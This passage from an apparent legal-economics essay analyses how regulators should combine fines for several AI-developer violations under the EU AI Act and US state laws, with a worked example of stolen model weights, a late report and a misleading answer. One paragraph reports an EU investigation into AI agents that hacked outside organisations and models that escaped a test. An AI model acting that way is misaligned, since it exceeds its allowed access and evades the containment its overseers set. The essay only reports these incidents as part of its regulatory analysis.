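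Mercy has also been offered as a separate justification for reducing the total. Roberts and Harris describe a 25-year-old who has committed 100 burglaries, each worth six months in prison, for a total of 50 years. Even if he served only half, he would lose most of the prime of his life, so a court might reduce the total out of mercy.

Ryberg (2005), in *Retributivism and Multiple Offending*, rejects this defence as flawed in theory and no help to courts deciding actual cases. Bagaric and Alexander add that mercy depends on a judge's sympathy, which does not determine how large the reduction should be. They also consider mercy unnecessary because the principle of proportionality already protects offenders from excessive punishment.

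The case for mercy is even weaker for companies, because a company has no prime of life to lose. A regulator might sympathise with a struggling founder, but reducing fines for that reason would make companies with less appealing founders pay more for the same conduct.

### One response to several wrongs

In *Retributivism and Totality* (2017), the philosopher Christopher Bennett questions whether punishments should be added up. He argues that the state punishes to dissociate itself from a wrong, because carrying on as normal would condone it. People can dissociate themselves from several wrongs at once. In his example, a guest at a reception meets Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and considers him responsible for numerous wrongs. The guest has to find one way of treating Kissinger that acknowledges all of them, and would be unlikely to decide how coldly to treat him for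 each wrong separately.

On this view, what an offender deserves can depend on when the court judges him. A court that sentences a burglar for five crimes together has to decide what stance the state takes towards him now, and the resulting sentence need not equal the sum of the sentences he would have received if judged after each crime.

Bennett's argument suits companies better than arguments based on crushing hardship or mercy, because it does not depend on the offender's suffering. A regulator could describe all four violations in one decision and impose a single fine. In the WhatsApp case, the Irish regulator similarly proposed to record three violations formally but fine the company only for the most serious.

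That case also shows a weakness in the argument. Drápal (2023), in *Sentencing multiple conviction offenders*, concludes that punishment expresses censure mainly through the hardship it imposes, and much less through the announcement of the sentence. If that is right, a violation that the regulator records without increasing the fine receives very little censure. This seems especially true for a large company, which can easily tolerate a few more critical paragraphs in a decision.

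Bennett also gives no way to calculate the single response, beyond considering how individual cases strike us. Hoskins (2017), in *Multiple-Offense Sentencing Discounts*, examines three retributive defences of the discount: the appeal to ordinary practices of blame, an absolute maximum punishment, and reduced fault. He finds each of them either implausible or dependent on reasons that are not retributive. He thinks theories that combine desert with other aims can justify the discount. One such aim is deterrence, which can support a lower total.

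### Keeping minor violations below grave ones

If a court adds up the sentences for a series of minor crimes, the total can exceed the sentence for one terrible crime. Roberts and Harris note that five burglaries at one year each would lead to the same sentence as a much more serious offence, such as manslaughter. Some theorists hold that no number of car thefts could be as wrong as a single rape, so the total sentence for the thefts should always be lower.

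Ashworth and Wasik consider this the most promising basis for totality, and cite research suggesting that most of the public supports some version of the principle. They would normally keep the total within the sentencing range for the most serious offence, and let the other offences raise it within that range.

They also describe two formulas from other countries. Martin Borgeke, a Swedish appeal judge, developed the slow decline already described, under which 17,000 fines of $2,500 come to about $25,800. The traditional German model gives full weight to the gravest offence and roughly half weight to each of the others, so the same fines would come to about $21 million. The German model therefore does little to stop the total for many minor violations from exceeding the fine for a grave one.

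The best reply is that many small wrongs can together be as bad as a large one. Bennett mentions Ryberg's suggestion that judges may be poor at assessing cases with many victims. If they are, the widespread feeling that small crimes never add up to a grave one may be a mistake, and its popularity is weak evidence that it is right. Ranking offences by gravity also justifies only an upper limit on the total penalty. It gives no reason for a discount when the penalties for three minor violations add up to far less than the penalty for a grave one.

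For some fines on companies, the maximum penalty for a more serious breach works well as an upper limit on the total for a lesser one. In New York, a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement can owe up to $1,000 a day. After 1,000 days, the total could reach $1 million, the maximum for a first failure to report a theft of model weights that led to a death. A court could reasonably keep the penalty for the missing statement well below that.

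The reply is stronger, however, when a company does a little harm to many people. A developer that unlawfully took €2 from each of 50 million users would have taken €100 million. Each loss is trivial, but together they are graver than most single thefts. Ranking by gravity should therefore protect a company whose violations are minor even when taken together, such as a long series of forms filed late, but not one whose violations are minor only when each victim is considered separately.

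### Counting a shared wrong once

The least problematic defence of a lower total is that nobody should be punished twice for the same wrong. Ashworth and Wasik give the example of a robber who carries a weapon. A prosecutor can charge only the robbery and treat the weapon as making it worse, or charge the robbery and the weapon possession separately. The total should be the same either way, because the robber did the same thing. If he committed the robbery last week and carried the weapon this week, they would expect a higher total.

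Rory Kelly's proposal for English judges rests on the same idea. A regulator can apply it by adding up the fines and subtracting the amount for the shared wrong once. If two violations share no wrong, the company pays both fines in full. If the second violation consists entirely of the shared wrong, the regulator should fine the company only for the first, which is called absorption.

This isn't really a discount, since the company still pays in full for everything it did wrong. The regulator is only correcting a mistake it could have avoided when it set the individual fines. The bulk-discount objection therefore doesn't apply. Bagaric and Alexander argue that five offences cause as much harm when one offender commits them as when five do, but here the shared harm happened only once. The argument also applies fully to companies, because it doesn't depend on sympathy for the offender or on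 the offender's suffering.

Several violations can stem from the same fault but cause separate harms. In the Australian Clinical Labs case, the same inadequate security exposed the data of about 223,000 people. Suppose neglecting security deserved a penalty of A$2 million and the harm to each person deserved another A$10. The right total would be about A$4.2 million, counting the neglect once and the harm for each person. Counting the neglect again for every person would produce about A$446 billion. The judge did not calculate the penalty this way, but the example shows how the theoretical maximum in such cases becomes absurd.

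Violations can also be closely connected when the wrongs they involve are entirely separate. In another of Ashworth and Wasik's examples, a burglar takes car keys from a house, steals the owner's car and drives it dangerously until the police catch him. The three offences follow one another directly, yet Ashworth and Wasik would expect a court to add the sentences together to some extent. The people he endangered on the road had nothing to do with the burglary. If the court reduced the sentence for dangerous driving just because it was part of the same incident, the burglar would benefit from having broken into a house first.

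Overlap therefore supports grouping violations that share a wrong, which is narrower than grouping all the violations in one incident. This is a problem for the European Data Protection Board's test, which links violations through a unitary will and closeness in context, time and space. Those links are evidence that two violations share a wrong, but they do not prove it. Justice Moore came closer to testing for a shared wrong in *Cahill* when he asked whether the differences between two threats had made the second one worse.

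In the invented case, the missing risk assessment and the poor security endangered the same patients, so the two fines overlap. Suppose €6 million of each €10 million fine is for that danger. The regulator should subtract €6 million once, leaving a total of €34 million. The late report is mostly a separate wrong, because it delayed any warning to other hospitals, and so is the lie to the regulator. Ashworth and Wasik argue that an offence against the administration of justice, such as concealing evidence of another crime, violates a separate and important interest and should raise the total significantly.

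A general discount of 15% on all four fines would also produce €34 million, but it would cut the fine for lying by €1.5 million for no good reason. Suppose the developer had assessed its model and secured it properly, and its only breaches were reporting late and lying. It would owe €20 million, because those breaches share no wrong to subtract. The general discount would reduce that to €17 million.

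## How stacking and discounting change a developer's incentives

The fine a company deserves depends on its past conduct, but a combined fine also affects what the company and its competitors do next. Managers decide whether to test a model or report a theft partly by comparing the likely cost of each choice, and those costs differ depending on whether fines are stacked or discounted.

### The fine that matches the harm

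Economists usually start from a rule that Jeremy Bentham put forward in 1789 and the economist Gary Becker later made prominent. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), Becker concluded that if authorities catch every violation at no cost, the fine should equal the harm. If they catch only some violations, the fine has to be higher to make up for the ones they miss:

F = h / p

If poor security causes €20 million of harm (h) and the authority catches and fines half of such failures (p = 0.5), the fine (F) should be €40 million. The developer's expected fine (F × p) is then €20 million, the same as the harm, so it will pay for any security measure that prevents the harm and costs less than €20 million.

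Under this rule, a developer whose security would cost €25 million does better to leave the server unprotected and risk the fine. In the model, that is the right outcome because prevention costs more than the harm. But Becker also accepted that if an offence always does more harm than good, the fine should be high enough to stop it completely. Lying to a regulator is probably such an offence, since a company's main gain from it is escaping the law.

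If the same poor security breaches four overlapping duties and the authority imposes €40 million for each, the total is €160 million and the expected fine is €80 million, four times the harm. With n overlapping duties, stacking makes the total n times too high. The developer would have a reason to spend up to €80 million, or to hold back a useful model, to prevent €20 million of harm.

If the harms are separate, however, the authority needs to add the fines. If a late report causes another €5 million of harm by delaying a warning to other hospitals, the total harm is €25 million and the fine should be €50 million. Under absorption, the fine would stay at €40 million, and the developer would pay nothing for the delay.

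Stacking can also produce the right total by accident. An authority that ignores the probability of detection and charges €20 million for each of the four overlapping duties reaches €80 million, which is correct if it catches one such failure in four. But the number of duties in a statute doesn't depend on how often an authority catches violators, so stacking won't reliably produce the right total.

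The chance of detection can justify a large discount when a developer repeats a violation. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the chance of at least one conviction for n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. If an authority has a 10% chance of noticing any one unsafe test, it has a 65% chance of noticing at least one of ten. Suppose each test does €1 million of harm, and an authority that notices one will find the other nine. Applying Becker's rule to each test separately gives ten fines of €10 million, or €100 million. Applying it to the whole series gives the total harm of €10 million divided by 0.65, or about €15.4 million. Each later test still raises the developer's expected fine, because it makes the authority more likely to discover them all.

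### When the next violation costs nothing

Stigler pointed out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Penalties that rise with the harm give someone who has already decided to break the law a reason to do less damage, an effect economists call marginal deterrence.

Absorption removes the financial reason to avoid any violation after the gravest, and a steep discount nearly does. Suppose a developer has to carry out 20 safety tests that cost €1 million each, and the fine for skipping one is €10 million. The developer expects a 50% chance that the authority will discover all the skipped tests and a 50% chance that it will discover none. Under stacking, skipping all 20 saves €20 million but leads to an expected fine of €100 million. Under halving, where each further fine counts half as much as the one before, the total never reaches €20 million, so the expected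 fine stays below €10 million and the developer saves money by skipping every test.

Marginal deterrence doesn't require stacking a fine for every duty broken, though. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) describes a polluter that causes $100 of harm with each gallon of waste it dumps in a lake. If its expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, it has the right incentive for each gallon. An authority can do the same for a developer by making each violation add as much to the expected fine as it adds to the harm.

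Marginal deterrence can be a reason to lower some fines. In *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1989), Shavell showed that when people choose between several harmful acts, penalties may need to rise more steeply with harm so that those who break the law anyway prefer the less harmful one. This result depends on each act being equally likely to be detected. If the fine for the worst act is already at its maximum, the authority can make penalties rise more steeply only by lowering the fines for the others. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994), Mookherjee and Png similarly concluded that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does.

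If a developer owes the maximum fine as soon as it misses a reporting deadline, the fine gives it no further reason to report. If the fine is smaller for a report that arrives one day late, the developer still has a reason to report after missing the deadline.

Stacking has the same weakness once the total reaches a legal ceiling.

### When reporting an incident pays

A developer that discovers a theft of its model's weights often knows about it before the regulator does. If it reports the theft, it pays a fine F for the violations that the report reveals. If it conceals the theft, the regulator finds out with probability q, and the developer then pays F plus an extra penalty C for the concealment. The expected cost of concealing is q(F + C), so reporting is cheaper only if:

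F < q(F + C)

Rearranging this gives the smallest extra penalty that makes reporting worthwhile:

C > F(1 − q) / q

The table shows what this means when F is €100 million.

| Chance that the regulator finds out | C must exceed |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | €11 million |
| 1 in 2 | €100 million |
| 1 in 4 | €300 million |
| 1 in 10 | €900 million |

Under absorption, C is zero if the concealment is not the gravest violation. Concealing then costs the developer qF on average, which is less than F, so it saves money unless the regulator is certain to find out.

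A partial discount weakens the incentive to report, but less than a full discount does. If C is €100 million and the authority imposes it in full, reporting is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is above 50%. If the authority imposes only a quarter of C, the chance has to be above 80%. Australian Clinical Labs paid A$4.2 million for poor security and A$800,000 for late notification. By the same calculation, penalties of those sizes would make reporting cheaper only if the chance of discovery was above 84%.

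Stacking fines for the violations behind an incident can also discourage reporting, because it raises F. If each violation is fined California's maximum of $1 million, a developer whose report would reveal one other violation should report only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. The threshold rises to 80% if the report would reveal four other violations, and to almost 99% if it would reveal 80 unsafe tests.

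New York's higher maximum for later violations discourages concealment when a developer has few other violations to hide. If concealment costs $3 million and the only other violation costs $1 million, the chance of detection below which concealing is less expensive than reporting falls to 25%. With four other violations, which could cost $10 million, that threshold is 77%. The incentive to report depends on how large the penalty for concealment is compared with the penalties for everything a report would reveal.

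These calculations assume that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average cost, and that neither reporting nor concealing affects its reputation. A cautious developer would report for a smaller C, because concealing exposes it to the larger fine. Reputation can raise or lower the C needed. If customers would cancel €50 million of contracts on learning of the theft, however they learned of it, C would have to exceed €150 million at a 50% chance of discovery. But if customers punish a cover-up more than a theft, that extra penalty reduces the C needed.

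The calculations also treat the company as a single decision-maker. A security manager who expects to lose their job over the theft may hide it even when the company would save money by reporting it. Polinsky and Shavell note that employers can't always control this behaviour by cutting pay or threatening dismissal, and that personal criminal liability may then be useful.

### Lower fines for developers that report

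Instead of raising C, a regulator can charge less when a developer reports. If it reduces the fine by R, the condition becomes:

C > (F(1 − q) − R) / q

With F at €100 million and a one-in-four chance of discovery, a reduction of €50 million lowers the extra penalty needed from €300 million to €100 million. If the reduction is more than €75 million, the developer will report even without an extra penalty.

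A large reduction for self-reporting need not weaken deterrence much. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, the fine is $1,000 and the authority catches 10% of violators, so the expected fine is $100. If violators can pay $99 by reporting themselves, they will do so, and breaking the law will cost them almost as much as before.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of this arrangement. The authority doesn't have to spend money on detecting people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Polinsky and Shavell add that an early report can limit the damage, as when a company reports a toxic leak in time to contain it. A prompt report of stolen model weights could similarly give hospitals time to protect their systems.

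Under Becker's rule, a developer that reports should pay a fine equal to the harm, h, because a report makes detection certain. One that conceals should pay h/q. The difference, h(1 − q)/q, equals the threshold for C in the concealment condition when F equals the harm. With €25 million of harm and a one-in-four chance of discovery, the developer should pay €25 million if it reports and €100 million if it doesn't.

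The regulator could describe the €75 million difference as a separate fine for concealment or as a reduction for reporting. Both give the developer the same incentive, but an authority that applies absorption could remove a separate fine. Absorption leaves the difference intact if the authority instead sets the main fine at €100 million and reduces it only for developers that report.

A developer can also avoid the choice between reporting and concealing by not looking for incidents. Polinsky and Shavell cite the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's warning that companies may have a perverse incentive not to monitor their employees if discovering and reporting violations makes the company liable. The same could be true of monitoring AI agents. If so, the penalty for failing to monitor has to satisfy the same condition as C, or the developer will pay least by not looking.

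### Stacking as the default

Stacking is simple because an official can add up the fines without deciding which violations share a harm. It's also hard to game, since a developer gains nothing by presenting several decisions as one launch plan. And because each violation adds its own fine, a developer that has already broken one rule still has a reason to obey the others, at least until the total reaches a ceiling.

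Stacking also makes fines easier to predict, once developers know how a court will count the violations. This matters because companies respond to the penalty they expect, which may differ from the one they would receive. Polinsky and Shavell note that if penalties for the same act vary widely and people have only a rough idea of the range, raising the average may have little effect.

The main objection to stacking fines is that the total depends on how finely lawmakers divide the duties. If they replace a single duty to secure a model with separate duties on passwords, encryption, software updates, access records and staff training, a developer that neglects all five could owe five times as much for the same unprotected server.

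Stacking fines also gives companies more reason to settle weak cases against them. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company will pay up to its expected fine plus its legal costs to avoid a trial. A developer with a 10% chance of losing and €5 million in legal costs would pay up to €9 million to settle a €40 million claim. If the authority divides the same conduct into ten overlapping violations and claims €400 million, the developer would pay up to €45 million, although the evidence is no stronger. Settlements also prevent courts from setting precedents, so a judge may never review how the authority counted the violations.

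### Discounting as the default

Discounting can keep the total fine close to the harm even if lawmakers write many overlapping duties. It also makes reporting more affordable by lowering F, provided the authority doesn't reduce the penalty for concealment too.

But the bulk discount gives a developer that plans to ignore two duties a reason to ignore both in the same incident, because it then pays less. Subtracting only the shared harm largely avoids this, since the fine for the second violation still equals the harm it adds.

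Routine reductions can also make fines too low to deter. *OSHA's Discount on Danger*, an advocacy report on the US workplace safety agency OSHA, examined three sets of data and concluded that the agency's penalty reductions threatened to cancel the deterrent effect of its citations. The report did not examine discounts for several violations in one incident, but managers who expect a large reduction for any reason have less to fear from a fine.

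### How companies respond to larger and more likely fines

Studies of mines and factories offer some evidence on whether companies behave as these models predict. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration raised its fines in April 2007 and announced that October that it would carry out every inspection the law required. Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, used data from 2004 to 2009 to separate the effects of the two changes.

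Average fines more than tripled, but accidents did not detectably change in response. After the October announcement, accidents fell relative to their earlier trend by roughly 40% at surface mines and 20% at underground mines in areas where the local office had increased inspections by more than the median.

This doesn't show that larger fines are ineffective. The higher fines applied for only about nine months before the period in which Gmeiner and Gmeiner measured the effect of more inspections, and many were still small. In one official example, a coal mine's average fine rose from $68 to $586. The extra inspections also came after the increase in fines, so mines may have responded to the combination. Gmeiner and Gmeiner mention a study by Li that found safety improved after the increase, but it concentrated on the most serious violations, for which fines can reach hundreds of thousands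 of dollars.

The result for underground mines also depends heavily on the trend in accidents. Average accidents fell by a slightly larger percentage where local offices had not increased inspections. Gmeiner and Gmeiner attribute this to a decline that had begun before the policy changed.

Larger fines appear to have worked in Florida. The state substantially increased its penalties for "high-priority" air pollution violations after the federal Environmental Protection Agency found them inadequate in 2012. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell 2019) compared changes at Florida's plants with changes at plants elsewhere. Emissions in Florida fell by roughly 31%, and compliance rose by between 0.15% and 43.1%, depending on the group of plants.

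Plants outside the high-priority group also improved, although enforcement against them had changed little. According to Blundell, plants also consider how much a future violation would cost if it moved them into the group with higher penalties. New York's threefold increase for later violations could work the same way. But the federal review may also have led companies to expect stricter enforcement in general, so higher fines might not explain all of the improvement.

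A fine can also deter companies that didn't receive it. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine reduced water pollution violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, and that the effect was almost as strong at other plants as at the fined one. If AI developers respond similarly, an authority doesn't need to make each company's total large enough to deter violations by itself.

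Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, compared how the size and likelihood of penalties affected pollution, using wastewater records from 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. Where enforcement was strong, larger penalties and more likely penalties both reduced pollution, and likelihood had the greater effect. Where enforcement was weak, increasing either one was associated with more pollution. They suggest that small penalties may weaken managers' own desire to obey the law without deterring them enough to make up for it. On average, the plants discharged only about a third of what their permits allowed, so much of the study concerns companies that were already doing better than the law required. AI developers under pressure to release a model might behave differently.

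Reviews of the wider research are less encouraging about fines alone. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014) summarised 106 studies, rated the overall quality of the evidence as low, and could draw no conclusion about punitive sanctions because the results were mixed. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and Simpson, 2016), a later meta-analysis of 58 studies, found that regulatory policies such as inspections were the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, and even that effect was inconsistent. Combinations of approaches deterred companies more consistently.

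In Becker's formula, doubling the fine and doubling the chance of detection have the same effect on a risk-neutral company. The studies of mines and chemical plants suggest that the chance of detection often matters more. This strengthens the case against any method that discourages reporting, because an authority that receives fewer reports has to find more violations itself.

### Harm larger than a company can pay for

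If a catastrophic harm exceeds a company's assets, the company can't pay a fine equal to the harm. Becker concluded that authorities then need to add other punishments, such as prison, to fines. When detection is uncertain, even smaller harms can require a fine the company can't pay. For example, a developer with €5 billion in assets and a 50% chance of detection can pay the fine that Becker's rule requires only if the harm is €2.5 billion or less.

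Stacking fines doesn't add deterrence once the company has no money left to pay them. A developer that would go bankrupt after a €10 billion disaster has no further financial reason to prevent a €100 billion one.

An authority can partly avoid this problem by fining the dangerous act before any disaster happens. Polinsky and Shavell note that h can stand for expected harm when the actual harm is uncertain. If releasing a model without safeguards creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of €100 billion in harm, the expected harm is €100 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine should be €400 million, which a large developer could pay. But the chance of a disaster that has never happened is hard to estimate, and an estimate of 1 in 100 would raise the fine to €4 billion.

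An authority can also make it harder to use a model whose developer ignores the rules. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that governments keep a register of the most advanced models and require other companies to use only registered ones, with fines based on turnover as a backup. A developer that refused to register would lose customers immediately, even if its model had not yet harmed anyone and whether or not it could afford to pay for any harm.

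## One AI incident worked through from count to final fine

Earlier examples gave each of the invented developer's four violations the same fine of €10 million. A real authority would probably set a different fine for each, and the total would then depend heavily on which violations it grouped. The calculation below follows Article 101 of the EU AI Act, but the fines and weights are illustrative because the European Commission has published no method for setting or combining fines under that article.

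### Counting four violations

The developer has a turnover of €20 billion and provides a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for the risk that highly capable models could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out extra duties for providers of such models. *Article 91* (European Commission) covers the duty to answer the Commission's requests for information.

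| Violation | Duty | Fine on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | €200 million |
| Poor security | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure, Article 55(1)(d) | €120 million |
| Late report | Report serious incidents "without undue delay", Article 55(1)(c) | €80 million |
| Misleading answer | Supply the information requested, Article 91(5) | €40 million |

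This count treats each breached duty as one violation, but the European Commission could count more. The security duty covers both the model and the hardware it runs on, so a strict official might see two violations. If the developer repeated its misleading answer in its written defence, that could be a fifth violation, because the Commission's procedural regulation requires the defence to be correct and complete too.

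The developer has some arguments for a lower count. When the Commission requests information, it must mention the fines for misleading answers, so if it left that out, the developer could contest the fourth fine. The developer could not blame its lawyers for the answer, because under Article 91 a client remains fully responsible for what its lawyers supply.

The fine could fall much further if the thieves stole a model the developer had not yet released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The developer could argue that the first three duties therefore did not apply, so the fine would be at most €40 million, for the misleading answer. The Commission could reply that the duty to mitigate risks expressly includes risks from a model's development.

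The same question has come up in practice. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Commission's follow-up questions to both companies include how many incidents happened and how the companies have changed their security since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A misleading reply could lead to a separate fine, whether or not the incidents do.

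In the invented case, the developer had already released the model, so all four violations stand.

### Where the single fines could come from

Article 101's 3% limit is €600 million for this developer. The Commission could rate each violation against that limit using the seriousness bands in the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on privacy fines. The low band runs up to 10% of the maximum, the medium band from 10% to 20%, and the high band above 20%.

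The €200 million fine for the unmitigated risk is a third of the maximum and falls in the high band. The fine for poor security is 20% of the maximum, on the border between medium and high. The fine for the late report is in the medium band at about 13%, and the fine for the misleading answer is in the low band at about 7%.

The last of these figures is the easiest to dispute. Italy's privacy regulator treated OpenAI's failure to carry out an order properly as highly serious, and misleading the Commission is arguably worse. If the Commission moved the misleading answer to the bottom of the high band, the fine for it would rise from €40 million to €120 million.

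### Combining the fines

Stacking the four fines gives €440 million, and absorption gives €200 million. If the Commission treats all four violations as one group and halves the weight each time, the total is €285 million:

200 + 120/2 + 80/4 + 40/8 = 285

The grouping tests described earlier mostly support a smaller group, made up of the unmitigated risk and the poor security. If the Commission groups only these two and gives the poor security a weight of one half, the total is €380 million, or 1.9% of turnover:

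200 + 120/2 + 80 + 40 = 380

A weight of one half means that €60 million of the security fine is for a danger that the first fine already covers. The total would be €410 million if the overlap were €30 million, and €350 million if it were €90 million.

Grouping the violations differently has a similar effect. If the Commission added the late report to the group at a weight of one quarter, the total would fall from €380 million to €320 million. If it instead found that the developer had delayed the report and misled officials as part of one plan, it could put those two violations in a second group and halve the smaller fine, which would make the total €360 million.

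Grouping also limits how much a higher count of violations raises the total fine. Suppose the Commission splits the poor security into two violations, one for the model and one for the hardware, and sets a fine of €120 million for each. Under stacking, the total rises by €120 million. Under grouping, if both belong to the same group as the unmitigated risk, the extra violation is weighted at one quarter and adds only €30 million.

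The weights would matter again if the Commission lost part of the case on appeal. If the Court of Justice annulled the finding on unmitigated risk, subtracting its €200 million from the €380 million would leave €180 million. That would be too low, because the poor security would no longer overlap with another violation and should return to its full weight, for a total of €240 million. The Court could make this correction itself, but would struggle to if the Commission had followed the English practice and attached the whole €380 million to the gravest violation.

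### Applying the ceiling

All the totals so far are below the €600 million limit, so the Commission would not have to decide whether the limit applies to the whole decision, each ground or each violation.

The choice of ceiling matters if each fine is doubled, to €400 million, €240 million, €160 million and €80 million. Stacking the fines gives €880 million, and grouping the unmitigated risk with the poor security gives €760 million. With a separate ceiling for each violation, the developer pays the full total. With one ceiling for all the violations, it pays €600 million under either method, so proving that the two violations overlap saves it nothing.

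The misleading answer also adds nothing to the fine, because the other three violations already bring it to the €600 million ceiling. If each ground in Article 101 has its own ceiling, which seems the best reading, the three safety violations share a ceiling of €600 million and the misleading answer adds €80 million. The developer then pays €680 million, again with or without the grouping.

The order of the steps also affects the total. If the Commission first shrank all four fines in proportion until they added up to €600 million, and only then halved the fine for poor security, the total would fall to about €518 million. Under the Board's guidelines for privacy fines, the authority applies the legal maximum after it has set and adjusted the fines, which gives a total of €600 million. That order seems right, because a ceiling is meant to prevent excessive totals, and €600 million is already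 less than the €760 million the Commission thought the conduct deserved.

### The same violations by a small developer

A developer with a turnover of €100 million has a ceiling of €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover (€3 million). Suppose the Commission sets fines of €10 million, €6 million, €4 million and €2 million for the same four violations. Stacking gives €22 million, and grouping the unmitigated risk with the poor security gives €19 million. Both totals exceed €15 million, so under a single ceiling the developer would pay €15 million with either method. If each violation had its own ceiling, it would pay the full €22 million or €19 million.

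The small developer's stacked fines total 22% of its turnover, compared with 2.2% for the large developer. One reason for the gap is that each of the small developer's fines is a larger share of the maximum. If the Commission rated the violations as equally serious in both cases, the small developer's fines would be €5 million, €3 million, €2 million and €1 million, or €11 million in all.

That is still 11% of turnover. The Board's guidelines allow a further reduction for small companies, which the Commission could also borrow. For a turnover between €50 million and €100 million, an authority may start from 8% to 20% of the usual amount, generally near 20% for a company at the top of the range. Twenty percent of €11 million is €2.2 million, or 2.2% of turnover. This is the same share as for the large developer because the ceiling's fixed sum of €15 million equals 3% of a €500 million turnover,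 and this developer has a fifth of that turnover. With the two violations grouped, the total would be €1.9 million.

Article 99's rule for smaller firms would protect this developer more directly. If Article 101 had the same rule and the developer qualified, its fine would be capped at €3 million instead of €15 million.

### The final check in both cases

In the last step of the Board's method, the authority checks whether the total fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. It considers how the violations add up, but does not count the same circumstance twice.

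For the large developer, the main question is whether €380 million, about a week's turnover, is enough to deter it. If the developer earned an extra €450 million by releasing the model before it had mitigated the risks, it would keep €70 million of that gain after the fine, so the Commission would have a good reason to raise the fine. The Board accepts a "deterrence multiplier" in some circumstances, although the result must stay within the legal maximum.

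The Commission should also check whether the fine for the late report gives developers a reason to report. Reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a briefing on the Commission's reporting template. But a report here would expose violations that carry €260 million in fines after grouping. Under the condition for reporting given earlier, a developer that cared only about fines would hide the theft unless the chance of discovery was above 76%, if never reporting it added only €80 million to the fine. The developer here reported three weeks late, and should pay less than one that never reported.

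For the small developer, the Commission would have to ask whether €15 million is too much. The developer might seek a reduction because it cannot pay, but the Board reserves this for exceptional circumstances. The company has to supply five years of financial data, plus projections for the current year and the next two, and show that the fine would irretrievably endanger its survival and that its assets would lose all or most of their value. Poor financial health is not enough, because the EU courts think a discount for that would give badly run companies an unfair advantage.

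A promising AI start-up could easily fail this test. If a larger company would buy it and keep its models running, its assets would keep much of their value, even if the fine used up all its cash. The plea is therefore a poor remedy for fines that were too high from the start. The Board tells authorities to reconsider the starting amount rather than adjust for turnover a second time at the end. In this case, that could bring the total down to €1.9 million.

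The Commission would then have to check whether the lower figure was enough. If the small developer saved €3 million by skipping the safety work, a fine of €1.9 million would not remove the gain. A total somewhat above €3 million would be easier to defend than €1.9 million or €15 million.

### Crediting an earlier national fine

Suppose a national privacy authority has already fined the large developer €50 million because the thieves also took customers' conversations. The Commission finds that €30 million of that fine punishes the same neglect of the server as its own fine. If the Commission deducts that €30 million, its fine falls from €380 million to €350 million, and the developer pays the two authorities €400 million in total.

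With the doubled fines and a single ceiling, the value of the credit depends on when the Commission applies it. If the Commission first subtracts the €30 million credit from the grouped total of €760 million, the remaining €730 million is above the €600 million ceiling, so the developer still pays €600 million. If the Commission applies the ceiling first and then subtracts the credit, the developer pays €570 million.

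Crediting before applying the ceiling is easier to justify. The developer would pay a total of €650 million to the two authorities. That is less than the Commission thought the four violations it handled deserved, so the developer would not be paying too much for the neglected server. Article 101 limits only the Commission's fines, so it doesn't support the objection that the ceiling should limit what the developer pays for the whole incident.

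The small developer would have the same difficulty. If €1 million of an earlier privacy fine overlapped with the Commission's, its grouped total would fall from €19 million to €18 million, but it would still pay €15 million.

### Which choices changed the result most

The table gives the Commission's fine in millions of euros before any adjustment in the final check. "Partial grouping" means grouping only the unmitigated risk and the poor security, with half weight for the second.

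| Method | Large developer | Large developer, fines doubled | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, ceiling for each violation | 440 | 880 | 22 |
| Stacking, ceiling for each ground | 440 | 680 | 17 |
| Stacking, one ceiling | 440 | 600 | 15 |
| Partial grouping, ceiling for each violation | 380 | 760 | 19 |
| Partial grouping, ceiling for each ground | 380 | 680 | 17 |
| Partial grouping, one ceiling | 380 | 600 | 15 |
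| Partial grouping, earlier fine credited, then one ceiling | 350 | 600 | 15 |
| All four grouped, weights halving | 285 | 570 | 14.25 |
| Absorption | 200 | 400 | 10 |

The size of the individual fines affected the totals most. Doubling them added €440 million to the large developer's stacked total, and adjusting them for seriousness and company size cut the small developer's stacked total from €22 million to €2.2 million. Even the new rating for the misleading answer added €80 million to the large developer's total, a bigger change than partial grouping made.

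The number of violations the Commission grouped had the next largest effect. Grouping some of them reduced the large developer's original total by €60 million, while grouping all four reduced it by €155 million. The credit for the earlier fine was worth at most €30 million.

The ceiling did not change the large developer's original fines, but it reduced the doubled total by up to €280 million and the small developer's total by up to €7 million. A large developer facing moderate fines should therefore focus on arguing about how serious each violation was and how the violations are grouped. A small developer has more to gain from asking the Commission to adjust the individual fines to its size.
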